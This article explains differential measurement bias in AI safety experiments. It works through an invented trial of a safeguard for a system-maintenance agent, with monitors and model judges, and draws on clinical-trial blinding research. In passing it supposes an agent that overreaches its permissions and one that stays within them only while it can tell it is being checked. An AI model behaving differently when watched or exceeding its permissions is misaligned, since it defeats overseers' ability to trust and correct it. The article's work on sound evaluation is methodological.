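# Differential measurement between arms in AI safety experiments

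## What it means to measure two arms differently

Differential measurement occurs when researchers count an event in two groups and the procedure for finding and recording it makes different mistakes in one group than in the other. The counts can then differ even though the groups behaved alike, or match even though they behaved differently. Clinical researchers have long dealt with this problem, which they usually call ascertainment bias or detection bias. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, traces the algebra to a 1954 paper by Bross. The problem also arises in AI safety research because researchers seldom observe failures directly. They rely on software to monitor the system and log what it did, and often on another AI model to decide whether that was a failure.

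### An invented experiment

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that maintains its computer systems. The agent receives a task, issues a series of commands and reports when it has finished. The company's main worry is that the agent will change or delete something the task didn't permit it to touch, so its engineers build a safeguard. Before each risky command, the agent must write down a reason, and a second program checks the command against the task's permissions and can block it. To test the safeguard, the engineers prepare 2,000 tasks and randomly assign 1,000 to run with it and 1,000 to run without it. Each group of runs is an *arm* of the experiment. The runs with the safeguard are the treatment arm, and the runs without it are the control arm.

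Every run has a *true outcome*, which is whether the agent overstepped its permissions. Reading 2,000 long runs would take too long, so the engineers work from a *recorded outcome* produced by a chain of instruments. A log stores the agent's commands and the text around them. A *monitor* scans the log and flags suspected failures. A *judge*, which can be a person but in this experiment is a language model, then reads each flagged run and labels it a failure or not. A run is recorded as a failure only if the monitor flags it and the judge labels it a failure.

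Two numbers describe how well such a chain performs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it records as failures. Its *specificity* is the share of non-failures that it records as non-failures. Now suppose the safeguard is worthless, and the agent fails 100 times in each arm. The written reasons still give the monitor and the judge more to go on, and the second program leaves entries of its own in the log. The figures might come out like this:

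| | With safeguard | Without safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True failures | 100 | 100 |
| True failures visible in the log | 100 | 90 |
| Of these, flagged by the monitor | 95 | 75 |
| Of these, labelled failures by the judge | 90 | 60 |
| Sensitivity of the whole chain | 90% | 60% |
| Non-failures recorded as failures | 9 | 9 |
| Specificity of the whole chain | 99% | 99% |
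| Recorded failures | 99 | 69 |

Recorded failures are more than 40% higher with the safeguard, even though it had no effect. Differential measurement can just as easily hide a real benefit. If the safeguard cut true failures from 90 to 60, and the chain's sensitivity and specificity in each arm stayed as before, the engineers would record about 63 failures in each arm and might scrap a safeguard that prevents a third of the failures.

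### The exact definition

Write A for the arm, Y for the true outcome and R for the recorded outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a non-failure. Measurement is *non-differential* when both of these equalities hold:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = treatment) = P(R = 1 | Y = 1, A = control)

P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = treatment) = P(R = 1 | Y = 0, A = control)

The upper line requires equal sensitivity in the two arms, and the lower line requires equal false-positive rates, and therefore equal specificity. If either equality fails, the measurement is *differential*, meaning that among runs with the same true outcome, the chance of a recorded failure depends on the arm.

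The condition "with the same true outcome" affects which measurements count as differential. Suppose a chain has 80% sensitivity in both arms, and a safeguard halves true failures from 100 to 50. The chain misses 20 failures in the control arm and 10 in the treatment arm, but the measurement is non-differential because a failure has the same chance of discovery in either arm. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, has a formal definition of non-differential measurement that omits this condition. It defines the error as the recorded value minus the true value, and requires that the distribution of this error not depend on the treatment. Applied to a yes-or-no outcome, that definition would class this example as differential. The definition with the condition is more useful for counts of failures.

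*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of model judges that compare successive versions of an agent, distinguishes two ways a judge can be non-differential. A judge is conditionally non-differential if, for each task and true outcome, the chance of a given verdict is the same whichever version produced the run. It is marginally non-differential if its error rates, averaged over the tasks, are the same for both versions. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures on database tasks and 50% on web tasks, in both arms. In the control arm, which has no safeguard, 75 of 100 failures happen on database tasks; in the treatment arm, which has one, 25 of 100 do. The judge then catches 80% of failures in the control arm and 60% in the treatment arm, although it is equally likely to catch a failure on a given task in either arm. Conversely, a judge's error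 rates can differ between versions on individual tasks but match overall because the differences cancel when averaged.

The two equalities above concern the marginal rates because those enter the totals. The conditional version is more useful for finding the cause when one of them fails. The fix depends on whether the safeguard has shifted failures towards tasks that are hard to judge or the judge is responding to the style of the safeguarded agent's prose.

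Good overall accuracy does not guarantee either equality, as Crayton's data suggest. Six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model for an answer. An automatic scorer marked the answers that made unsupported claims. Crayton then drew an audit sample, a random set of cases from each arm with careful second labels, which contained 288 answers, 48 per condition. The scorer reached an F1 of 0.916 on the whole sample (F1 is a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, and 1 is perfect). Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. But those extremes rest on 1 of 38 answers and 7 of 21, the second labels came from another language model, and a formal test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

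The paired part of the study is harder to dismiss. On 300 matched pairs of model and question, the scorer measured a gap of 9.3 percentage points between a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge and a neutral prompt. The reference rater measured a gap of 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The scorer overstated the gap by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

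### The causal diagram

Epidemiologists often draw their assumptions as diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Hernán and Cole (2009) used such diagrams in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* to classify measurement errors. When the error is equal in both arms, one arrow runs from the treatment to the true outcome and another from the true outcome to the recorded outcome. A third arrow into the recorded outcome represents everything else that affects the record, such as a careless clerk or a weak judge. Nothing links the treatment to these other influences, so the treatment can change the record only by changing the true outcome.

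*Causal Inference* describes a street experiment that fits this drawing. An investigator looks up at the sky to see whether passers-by will look up too, and the collaborator who keeps the tally misses half of those who do. If the investigator's looking up has a strong effect on passers-by, the tally shows a weaker one. If it has no effect, the collaborator still misses half of the upward glances whether or not the investigator is looking up, so the tally correctly shows no difference. Hernán and Cole single out this case as the notable exception to the rule that measurement error produces bias, because the recorded association is also null when there is no true effect and the error is equal and independent.

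Differential measurement adds an arrow from the treatment to the side influences, which gives the treatment a path to the record that bypasses the true outcome. Hernán and Cole give the example of physicians who suspect that statins, which lower cholesterol, damage the liver, and so monitor patients on statins more closely than others. The records can then show more liver trouble among statin users even if the drug is harmless. In the safeguard experiment, the path runs from the safeguard through the written reasons to the monitor's flags and the judge's labels. Such a path can produce a recorded difference when there is no real one. It can also hide or reverse a real difference, depending on how the gap in error rates compares with the true effect.

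*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same distinction in AI evaluation, where model judges score an existing system against a changed one. If the judge is equally accurate on both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by a constant, and dividing by that constant recovers the true effect. If the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the arms, this correction no longer works. The argument applies to both live traffic and fixed test sets, because the distortion depends mostly on how the judge behaves rather than where the scoring takes place.

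Using the same judge with the same instructions in both arms does not guarantee the same error rates in both. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads (the full records of an agent's steps). Error rates from one agent therefore do not generally carry over to another. A safeguard that has any effect changes the agent's trajectories, so it can also change the judge's error rates.

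### Why random assignment does not remove it

With enough runs, random assignment balances the two arms on whatever existed before the treatment began, such as task difficulty and how careful users are. It cannot remove the bypass in the diagram, because the bypass starts at the treatment. A larger experiment does not help either. With 100,000 runs in each arm, the invented chain would record about 9,900 failures in one arm and 6,900 in the other, and the engineers would have a very precise estimate of an effect that does not exist.

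Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, describes an example with human subjects. Participants read a claim and rate the credibility of its source, which is randomly presented as a religious or a scientific authority. Even if the framing doesn't change what people believe, those who see the scientist may overstate their confidence to look sensible, and those who see the religious figure may understate theirs because they think the investigators are irreligious. The ratings would then differ between the arms even though the beliefs are the same. Bulbulia concludes that randomisation does not protect against this, and offers no easy solution.

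Blinding, which means keeping a person or judge from knowing which arm a case belongs to, closes only part of the bypass. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, describe a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that causes severe headaches. Patients with headaches get more MRI scans, which turn up symptomless brain tumours that would otherwise have gone undetected, so the drug arm ends up with more tumour diagnoses although the drug causes no tumours. This can happen even if no doctor knows who took the drug. A judge model with no information about the arms is in a similar position if the safeguard leaves more text for it to read.

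### What to call it

In epidemiology, the strict term for this problem is measurement bias, or information bias. People who meet it in an experiment often call it a confound, but confounding, as Higgins and colleagues define it, occurs when the assignment of treatment and the outcome have common causes. A random draw assigned the arms in the safeguard experiment, so there is no common cause. Even specialists use the term loosely. Bulbulia points out that treatment and outcome share no cause in the case of the credibility ratings, yet lists that case among "eight examples of confounding bias".

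Experimental psychologists use "confound" more broadly, for anything that varies along with the treatment and could explain the result. The extra log entries in the safeguard arm are a confound in that sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which builds on a standard account of validity in experiments, also uses the term broadly. It distinguishes differences due to the AI system from those due to "confounders", and lists model updates in the middle of a study among the threats to validity.

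The distinction between confounding and differential measurement matters in practice because they need different remedies. A researcher can address confounding by randomising or by adjusting for the common cause in the analysis, but neither step corrects for a monitor that detects more in one arm. *Causal Inference* says that the structure of a measurement error determines which corrections can work, and that the best remedy is to improve the measurement.

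The clinical names are also confusing. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* treats detection bias, observer bias and ascertainment bias as synonyms. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) say detection bias arises when knowing the assigned treatment causes systematic differences in how people determine outcomes. The headache trial would fall outside that definition. In *Revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2.0)*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2016) replaced "detection bias" and related terms with "bias in measurement of the outcome" because the old terms caused so much confusion. "Differential measurement" is close to that phrase and does not depend on what the assessor knows.

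### Problems that look similar

Several other faults can create a misleading difference between two arms. Unlike most of them, differential measurement exists only in the labels, so relabelling every run without error would remove it.

Confounding would remain even if every label were correct. Suppose the engineers let each team decide whether to use the safeguard instead of assigning it at random, and the teams switch it on for their most dangerous tasks. There would then be more failures with the safeguard, because those tasks were more dangerous to begin with.

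Unequal care of the arms would also remain. Suppose engineers who want their safeguard to do well restart stuck runs by hand in the treatment arm but not in the control arm. The treatment arm really does have fewer failures, but because of the restarts rather than the safeguard. Unequal care can be hard to separate from unequal measurement. Higgins and colleagues (2024) discuss closer monitoring of patients on a new treatment as a departure from the intended care, and extra visits to a doctor as extra opportunities to find events. A single visit can be both, because a doctor who finds an early symptom may add it to the record and may also treat it, which changes the outcome.

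Losing participants can bias a comparison between arms even when every recorded outcome is correct. *Causal Inference* describes an invented trial of wasabi with 30 people in each arm, in which 17 die in each, so wasabi has no effect. But many people are lost to follow-up, especially those with heart disease and those in the wasabi arm. The investigator can still follow 9 people with wasabi and 22 without, and sees 4 and 11 deaths respectively. The risk ratio is 0.89, which makes wasabi look mildly protective. The same can happen with agent runs. If long, difficult runs time out while they wait for the safeguard's second program, and the engineers discard them, the treatment arm is left with its easier tasks. Discarding a run counts as losing a participant, whereas entering "no failure" for a run whose log has vanished is a measurement error.

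Arms can also become uneven when participants are enrolled. Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found that staff behaviour in a randomised trial in Bangladesh had led to large imbalances in the sizes of the two populations. Those differences in the denominators accounted for the differences in rates observed in the trial.

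In selective reporting, the measurements may all be sound. The engineers count five kinds of failure, find that the safeguard does well on one, and publish only that result.

In the remaining case, watching changes behaviour. Suppose the safeguard's requests for reasons make it plain to the agent that something is checking its commands, and the agent stays within its permissions for as long as the checks last. The number of failures really falls, and the infallible observer would find the record correct. But the improvement might not outlast the checks, especially with models that can recognise a test. Here the monitor changes what the agent does, whereas in a measurement problem it changes only what the engineers find out. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a monitor.

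### Three ways in

Differential measurement in AI experiments comes mainly from differences between arms in monitoring or judging, in logging, and in how failure is defined. All of these could occur in the safeguard experiment.

Monitoring and judging are unequal when the monitor is more likely to flag, or the judge to label, the same evidence of failure in one arm than in the other. The agent's written reasons might alert the judge to a forbidden command it would otherwise have missed, or might just as easily lead the judge to accept the command. The direction of the difference is therefore hard to predict.

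Logging is unequal when the log keeps evidence of failures more often in one arm than in the other. In the table, the log shows all 100 failures with the safeguard but only 90 without it, and even the best judge can't recover the missing ten from the log.

Unequal definitions are harder to notice because every instrument may be working correctly. A *failure definition* is the full rule for classifying a run as a failure, a non-failure or an exclusion, and it covers crashes, refusals and repeated attempts. Suppose the agent issues a forbidden command and the safeguard blocks it. In the control arm, the same command would go through and count as a failure. Whether the blocked command counts depends on whether the engineers care about damage or attempts, and either choice is defensible if it applies to both arms. The arms are not comparable if the rule counts attempts in the safeguard arm, where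 the second program lists them, but damage in the control arm, where only the damage leaves a trace. Crayton had a related problem because one of the prompts told the model to assume that the invented thing existed. An answer that counted as an unsupported claim elsewhere was compliance with that prompt. Correcting the scorer's errors could not make that prompt comparable with a neutral one.

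## How unequal error rates distort a comparison

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity of the measuring chain in each arm can use simple arithmetic to calculate how far the recorded comparison will differ from the true one. A difference of two or three percentage points in error rates between the arms is sometimes enough to reverse a result.

### The recorded failure rate

A recorded failure is either a true failure that the chain caught or a false alarm. If p is the true failure rate in an arm, true failures that the chain catches make up a share of runs equal to sensitivity times p. False alarms can come only from the remaining runs, so their share is (1 − specificity) times (1 − p). Adding the two gives

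recorded rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

In the treatment arm of the invented experiment, p was 10%, sensitivity was 90% and specificity was 99%. The formula gives a recorded failure rate of 9% plus 0.9%, or 9.9%, which matches the 99 failures recorded in 1,000 runs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for model judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. They show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false positive rate (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, this happens at a true rate of 75%. For the chain above, it happens at about 9%, so the chain overstates any failure rate below that.

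To compare two arms, the formula has to be applied to each one separately. Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) give it with separate error rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*. This leaves six unknowns (a true rate, a sensitivity and a specificity for each group), but the data supply only two recorded rates. Many combinations of true effect and measurement error therefore fit the same counts, and researchers cannot recover the true effect without outside information about the errors.

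### Separating the effect from the error

Let T stand for the treatment arm and C for the control arm, and write F for the false-positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. Subtracting one recorded rate from the other and rearranging gives

recorded difference = J_C × (p_T − p_C) + (Se_T − Se_C) × p_T + (F_T − F_C) × (1 − p_T)

Here Se is sensitivity and J_C is Youden's J for the control arm, which is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one in that arm. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. The term with J_C is the true effect, scaled down because the judge is imperfect. Everything after it comes from unequal measurement. That part depends on how common failures are in the treatment arm, but it doesn't shrink with the true effect and remains even when that effect is zero.

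*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives an example in which the judge records passes rather than failures. On the existing system, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.85. A changed system raises the true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65%, but the judge is 3 points less sensitive to its outputs. The true improvement adds 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points to the recorded difference, and the sensitivity gap removes 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The recorded difference is therefore −0.25 points, and the better system looks slightly worse. In general, the sign flips when the effect of unequal error rates opposes the true effect scaled by J and is larger than it.

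Small effects are easy to overturn in this way. In one of Crayton's comparisons with the neutral prompt, changing 7 of the 600 labels would erase the sign of the effect. Crayton also had two language models label all 1,200 responses in the paired data, and the effects estimated from their labels differed by up to 3.7 points.

The direction of the distortion depends on why the judge behaves differently between arms. If the judge is more willing to call something a failure in the treatment arm, its sensitivity and false-positive rate will both be higher there, and both differences raise that arm's recorded failure rate. If the judge has better evidence in the treatment arm, it will catch more failures and raise fewer false alarms, which have opposite effects on the recorded rate. Suppose better evidence raises sensitivity by 30 percentage points and cuts the false-positive rate by 1 point.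 This adds 2.1 points to the treatment arm's recorded rate if failures happen in 10% of runs, but subtracts about 0.7 points if they happen in 1% of runs.

### Three worked cases

In the experiment described earlier, the safeguard made failures easier to find. Cases A and B below assume that it makes them harder to find, because the agent's written reasons make a forbidden command look legitimate, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. In case C, the safeguard doesn't change sensitivity but causes more false alarms. Each cell lists the control arm before the treatment arm.

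| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10%, 10% | 10%, 12% | 1%, 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90%, 60% | 90%, 60% | 90%, 90% |
| Specificity | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 97% |
| Recorded failure rate | 9.0%, 6.0% | 9.0%, 7.2% | 1.9%, 3.9% |
| True change | none | up by a fifth | none |
| Recorded change | down by a third | down by a fifth | doubled |

In case A, the safeguard does nothing, but it appears in the records to prevent a third of failures. The entire 3-point drop comes from the 30-point sensitivity gap multiplied by the true failure rate of 10%.

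Case B is more dangerous, because the safeguard does harm. The real increase of 2 points adds 1.8 points to the recorded difference, and the sensitivity gap subtracts 3.6. Engineers who trusted the count would deploy a safeguard that causes failures, and would probably expect more safeguards of the same kind to bring further improvement.

Case C has the opposite distortion. In 1,000 runs per arm, the chain catches 9 true failures in each arm but adds about 10 false alarms in the control arm and about 30 in the treatment arm. A harmless safeguard therefore appears to double the failure rate, even though the judge correctly classifies at least 97% of the non-failures in both arms.

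With perfect specificity, as in cases A and B, the arithmetic is simpler still. There are no false alarms, each recorded rate is just sensitivity times the true rate, and so

recorded risk ratio = true risk ratio × (Se_T ÷ Se_C)

The ratio of sensitivities here is two-thirds, so a true ratio of 1 appears as 0.67 in case A, and a true ratio of 1.2 appears as 0.8 in case B. A safeguard measured this way could increase failures by 50% without raising the recorded rate.

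If specificity is perfect and sensitivity is equal in both arms, sensitivity cancels out of the ratio of failure rates. De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, show for vaccine studies that the estimate of relative effectiveness is then unbiased however low the sensitivity. A monitor that catches half of the failures in both arms therefore gives the right ratio. A monitor that catches 95% in the control arm and 80% in the treatment arm catches more failures in both, but it would show a 16% reduction in failures even if the treatment had no effect.

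### More runs make the wrong answer more certain

Collecting more data, the usual response to a doubtful result, does not correct for unequal error rates. In case A, 1,000 runs per arm would produce about 90 recorded failures in one arm and 60 in the other. The usual test statistic for the difference between two proportions, z, is then about 2.5, above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 10,000 runs per arm, the counts are about 900 and 600, and z is about 8. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction narrows from roughly 0.7–5.3 percentage points to 2.3–3.7 percentage points. The true reduction is zero, which is outside both intervals and much further outside the narrower one.

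van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that large samples compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths in epidemiology. They trace it to an analogy with noise, in which a longer recording brings out the signal. A larger sample does recover precision that random error has cost, although when a measurement is very unreliable the sample may have to be fifty times larger or more. It does not remove the bias.

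Large experiments are also vulnerable to gaps in error rates that would be harmless in small ones. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in both arms, specificity is perfect, and sensitivity is 90% in one arm and 85% in the other. The recorded rates are 9.0% and 8.5%. With 1,000 runs per arm, random variation would usually hide that half-point difference. With 25,000 runs per arm, the expected z is about 2. By making experiments this large practical, automated evaluation also makes it easier to detect differences that exist only in the measurement.

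### The claim that measurement error is conservative

People often defend imperfect measurement by arguing that errors blur the difference between groups, so any difference that still appears must be real and is probably larger than it looks. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* makes this argument against critics who complained that epidemiology produces too many false alarms. It argues that studies with misclassified exposures err towards missing real effects, because errors unrelated to disease status typically pull results towards no association.

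The reasoning is sound for a yes-or-no outcome when error rates are exactly equal in both arms. Both gaps in the formula are then zero, so the recorded difference is J times the true difference. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, J is 0.89, so a true fall of 5 points is recorded as a fall of about 4.5. A true difference of zero stays zero, and the sign is right as long as the judge does better than chance. The risk ratio also moves towards 1, unless specificity is perfect, in which case it doesn't change.

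Even then, the protection holds only on average over many repetitions, and a single study can still exaggerate an effect by chance. *Information bias*, a textbook chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, emphasises that the protection is an average. Van Smeden and colleagues add that if researchers report only the statistically significant results from noisy data, the reported estimates are likely to be substantially too large.

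Shrinkage is also not cautious for many safety claims. Suppose a company wants to show that a new version of its agent fails no more often than the old one, but the new version actually fails in 2% of runs and the old one in 1%. A chain with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity in both arms records 2.8% against 1.9%, so a doubling appears as an increase of less than half. This bias towards zero makes a dangerous change look milder. Van Smeden and colleagues point out more generally that the consequences of outcome error depend on whether a trial sets out to show that a treatment is better, equivalent or no worse.

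The defence fails altogether once the error rates differ. Case A has no true effect to shrink, but the records still show a large one. Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, simulated the same problem with a numerical outcome, based on a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy. Nab ran 50,000 simulated trials with 54 women per arm, in which the supplement raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. When the blood test read 5% too high in both arms, with some added noise, the average measured effect was 7.2. Equal error slightly exaggerated the effect, which can happen with numerical outcomes, but the false positive rate stayed at about 5%.

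Nab then applied the 5% overstatement to the supplement arm only. The average measured effect nearly doubled, from about 7 to 13.3 grams per litre, because the 5% applied to the whole haemoglobin level of around 127 and so added more than 6. When the supplement did nothing, 48% of the simulated trials found a significant effect. The rate of missed effects fell from about 20% with perfect measurement to 0.1%, so a researcher who looked only at the trial's power to detect effects would have thought the faulty measurement an improvement.

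Roughly equal error rates in the two arms do not guarantee bias towards zero, as Jurek, Greenland and Maldonado (2008) found using constructed examples in *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*. Suppose a safeguard cuts the invented agent's true failure rate from 10% to 9%, and the measurement has perfect specificity but detects 90% of failures without the safeguard and 85% with it. The recorded rates are 9.0% and 7.65%, so a 10% reduction looks like a 15% one. Eusebi and colleagues found the same problem in simulated vaccine studies with perfect specificity. The vaccine looked slightly better than it was when the test caught 92.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 97.5% in unvaccinated people, and worse than it was when those sensitivities were swapped.

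Jurek and colleagues advise researchers not to assume that error rates are exactly equal unless this follows logically from the facts of the study. Few AI experiments meet that standard, even when the same judge scores both arms. Anyone who calls a result conservative needs to show that the error rates match, or at least that any difference biases the comparison against the result.

### Why rare failures are the most exposed

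In the formula for the recorded difference, the sensitivity gap is multiplied by the failure rate and the false-positive gap by one minus the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, a one-point gap in specificity therefore shifts the recorded difference 99 times as much as a one-point gap in sensitivity. A chain that caught every failure in one arm and none in the other could shift the difference by only 1 point, while the 2-point specificity gap in case C shifts it by almost 2.

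False positives can badly distort a comparison of rare failures even when they are equally common in both arms. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, show that with equal error rates in both arms, the bias in the risk ratio depends on the true ratio, the control arm's true rate, and sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, that last quantity is 90. If a safeguard then halves a failure that happens in 20% of control runs, the recorded risk ratio is 0.53, close to the true 0.5. At a control rate of 1% the recorded ratio is 0.76, and at 0.1% it is 0.96, so the same safeguard appears to do almost nothing.

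When specificity differs between arms, the recorded ratio moves towards a false value instead of towards 1. The next table uses the error rates from case C and varies how common the failure is, for a safeguard that has no effect.

| True failure rate in both arms | Recorded, control | Recorded, treatment | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 20.4% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 1.18 |
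| 1% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 2.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 2.83 |

As failures become rarer, the ratio approaches 3, the ratio of the two false-positive rates. By the bottom row, the result reflects almost entirely the judge's errors rather than the agent's behavior.

Simulations by Eusebi and colleagues show that a small drop in specificity can increase the bias from unequal sensitivity. With perfect specificity, a 5-point gap in sensitivity biased the odds ratio (the odds of infection in vaccinated people divided by the odds in the unvaccinated) by less than 10%. When specificity fell to 99% in both groups, the bias ranged from 8% to 38% across the scenarios. It was largest in a scenario with the more effective of the two simulated vaccines, where infections among the vaccinated were rarest.

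A specificity gap of this size is also hard to notice. If the engineers in case C carefully read 100 non-failures from each arm, they should expect one false alarm in the control sample and three in the treatment sample. More than a fifth of the time, chance alone would give the control sample at least as many false alarms as the treatment sample. Checking the recorded failures is more practical, since case C produces only about 19 per 1,000 runs in the control arm and 39 in the treatment arm. Discarding the false alarms would leave about 9 in each arm and remove the spurious doubling, but the engineers could not tell from flagged runs whether the chain missed more failures in one arm than in the other.

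## What clinical trials show about assessors who know the treatment

Gaps in error rates between arms can arise when an assessor, the person who records a patient's outcome, knows which treatment the patient received. Clinical researchers have studied this cause closely. Some studies find that this knowledge biases results badly, while others find no average effect.

### How blind assessment arose

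Testing Treatments' *The need to avoid differences in the way treatment outcomes are assessed* traces blind assessment to 1784, when a commission appointed by Louis XVI investigated Anton Mesmer's claims about "animal magnetism". The commissioners blindfolded people and told them, sometimes falsely, whether they were receiving the magnetism. People felt its effects only when told they were receiving it. In 1918 the German physician Adolf Bingel compared two treatments for diphtheria and asked the ward's assistant physicians for their opinions without telling them what serum he was testing. He found no difference between the treatments.

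In the British streptomycin trial of 1948, only the assessors were blind to the treatment. The researchers thought it unethical to give dummy injections to tuberculosis patients in the control group, so patients and their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Survival, the main outcome, left little room for opinion, but chest X-rays left more, so doctors who did not know the treatment read them. An AI experiment can also use blind assessors when the agent can detect the safeguard, because whoever reads the logs does not need to know about it.

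### Who can be blind, and what it prevents

Blinding prevents different biases depending on who is blinded. Schulz and Grimes (2002) list its benefits for participants, trial staff and assessors. Participants and staff who know the treatment can change the outcomes themselves. Participants may respond to that knowledge, follow the regimen more or less faithfully, look for other treatments or drop out. Similarly, an AI agent may behave differently because it can detect the safeguard. Staff may give one group extra care, adjust its doses differently or withdraw its patients more readily, much as engineers might restart stuck runs in only one arm.

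An assessor who favours a treatment may rate the same condition more generously in patients who received it. Blinding assessors directly addresses this differential measurement. A patient who rates their own pain is also the assessor, so knowing which treatment they received can affect both how much pain they feel and how they rate it.

Blinding analysts is meant to stop them from choosing exclusions or statistical tests that favour one arm. In AI experiments, this would mean blinding the engineer who decides whether a crashed run counts. There is almost no evidence on how much blinding analysts matters. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding and found only one with usable data on statisticians. That study suggested no effect, but with very low certainty.

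Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, count as many as 11 groups that researchers might blind, including pharmacists and the writers of the manuscript. They also describe a survey in which trial authors gave 15 different working definitions of "double-blind", usually believing theirs was the most common. Under the 2010 version of CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for trials, authors should abandon the term and state who was blind and to what. Reports of "blinded" AI evaluations should give the same detail.

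*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. In 125 of them, someone involved knew the treatments and the main outcome needed an assessor. Only 26% of these reported blind assessment, and 51% gave no information about it. Trials reported blind assessment more often when the assessor had no other role in the trial (71%) than when a carer or physician did the assessing (24%).

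### The same patients, judged twice

The most direct way to measure how knowing the treatment affects an assessor's judgments is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Differences in the patients, their treatment or their care then cannot explain a difference between the two sets of results.

The best-known example is a Canadian trial in multiple sclerosis. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001, first published in 1994) describes the trial. One group of patients received intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system, with the steroid prednisone. Another received both drugs by mouth and a weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood. The control group received placebo drugs and a sham exchange. Two neurologists examined each patient at every assessment, and only one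 of them knew which treatment the patient was receiving.

The blinded neurologists' scores showed no benefit from either treatment, but the unblinded neurologists' scores showed a statistically significant benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months. Outcomes did not differ significantly between patients who guessed their treatment correctly and those who guessed wrong, which gives some reason to think the apparent benefit came from the neurologists' knowledge rather than the patients' beliefs. Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding had prevented a false positive.

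The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues point out in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that the bias appeared for only one of the two treatments and was inconsistent over time. When they recalculated the result as a yes-or-no outcome, the odds ratio for failure was 19% lower, and so better for the treatment, with the unblinded neurologists' assessments than with the blinded ones', but the confidence interval ran from 60% lower to 61% higher. Reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed the difference.

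To find out how typical such cases are, Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They obtained results for 21 trials with 4,391 patients, and most of the trials tested surgery or other procedures. For each trial they divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one, so a ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better to assessors who knew which patients had received it. The average ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which is usually described as a 36% exaggeration. If blinded assessors found a 50% failure rate in both arms, a bias of this size would make the treatment arm's rate look like 39%.

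Unblinded assessors were lenient towards all patients, but especially towards treated ones. In the control groups, they recorded 563 failures where blinded assessors recorded 686, or 18% fewer. In the treatment groups, they recorded 421 against 649, or 35% fewer. If the blinded labels were correct and the unblinded assessors raised no false alarms, the unblinded assessors' sensitivity would be 82% in the control groups and 65% in the treatment groups. A treatment with no effect would then appear to prevent about a fifth of failures.

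Such a bias can occur even when assessors agree on most patients. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Most of the disagreements must have cancelled out, because reclassifying 3% of patients would have removed the bias in the typical trial. The estimated effect depends on the difference between two counts of failures, so a few errors that favor the same arm can change it substantially. Suppose an AI experiment tests a safeguard with 100 runs in each arm, and each arm has 15 true failures. A judge that misses five failures in the treatment arm and makes no other errors is correct on 97.5% of runs, yet the safeguard appears to prevent a third of failures.

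Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against blindly reassessing only some of the patients to validate the unblinded assessments, because such a comparison has too little statistical power. Repeating a neurological examination is expensive, but researchers can submit every stored AI run to a judge twice.

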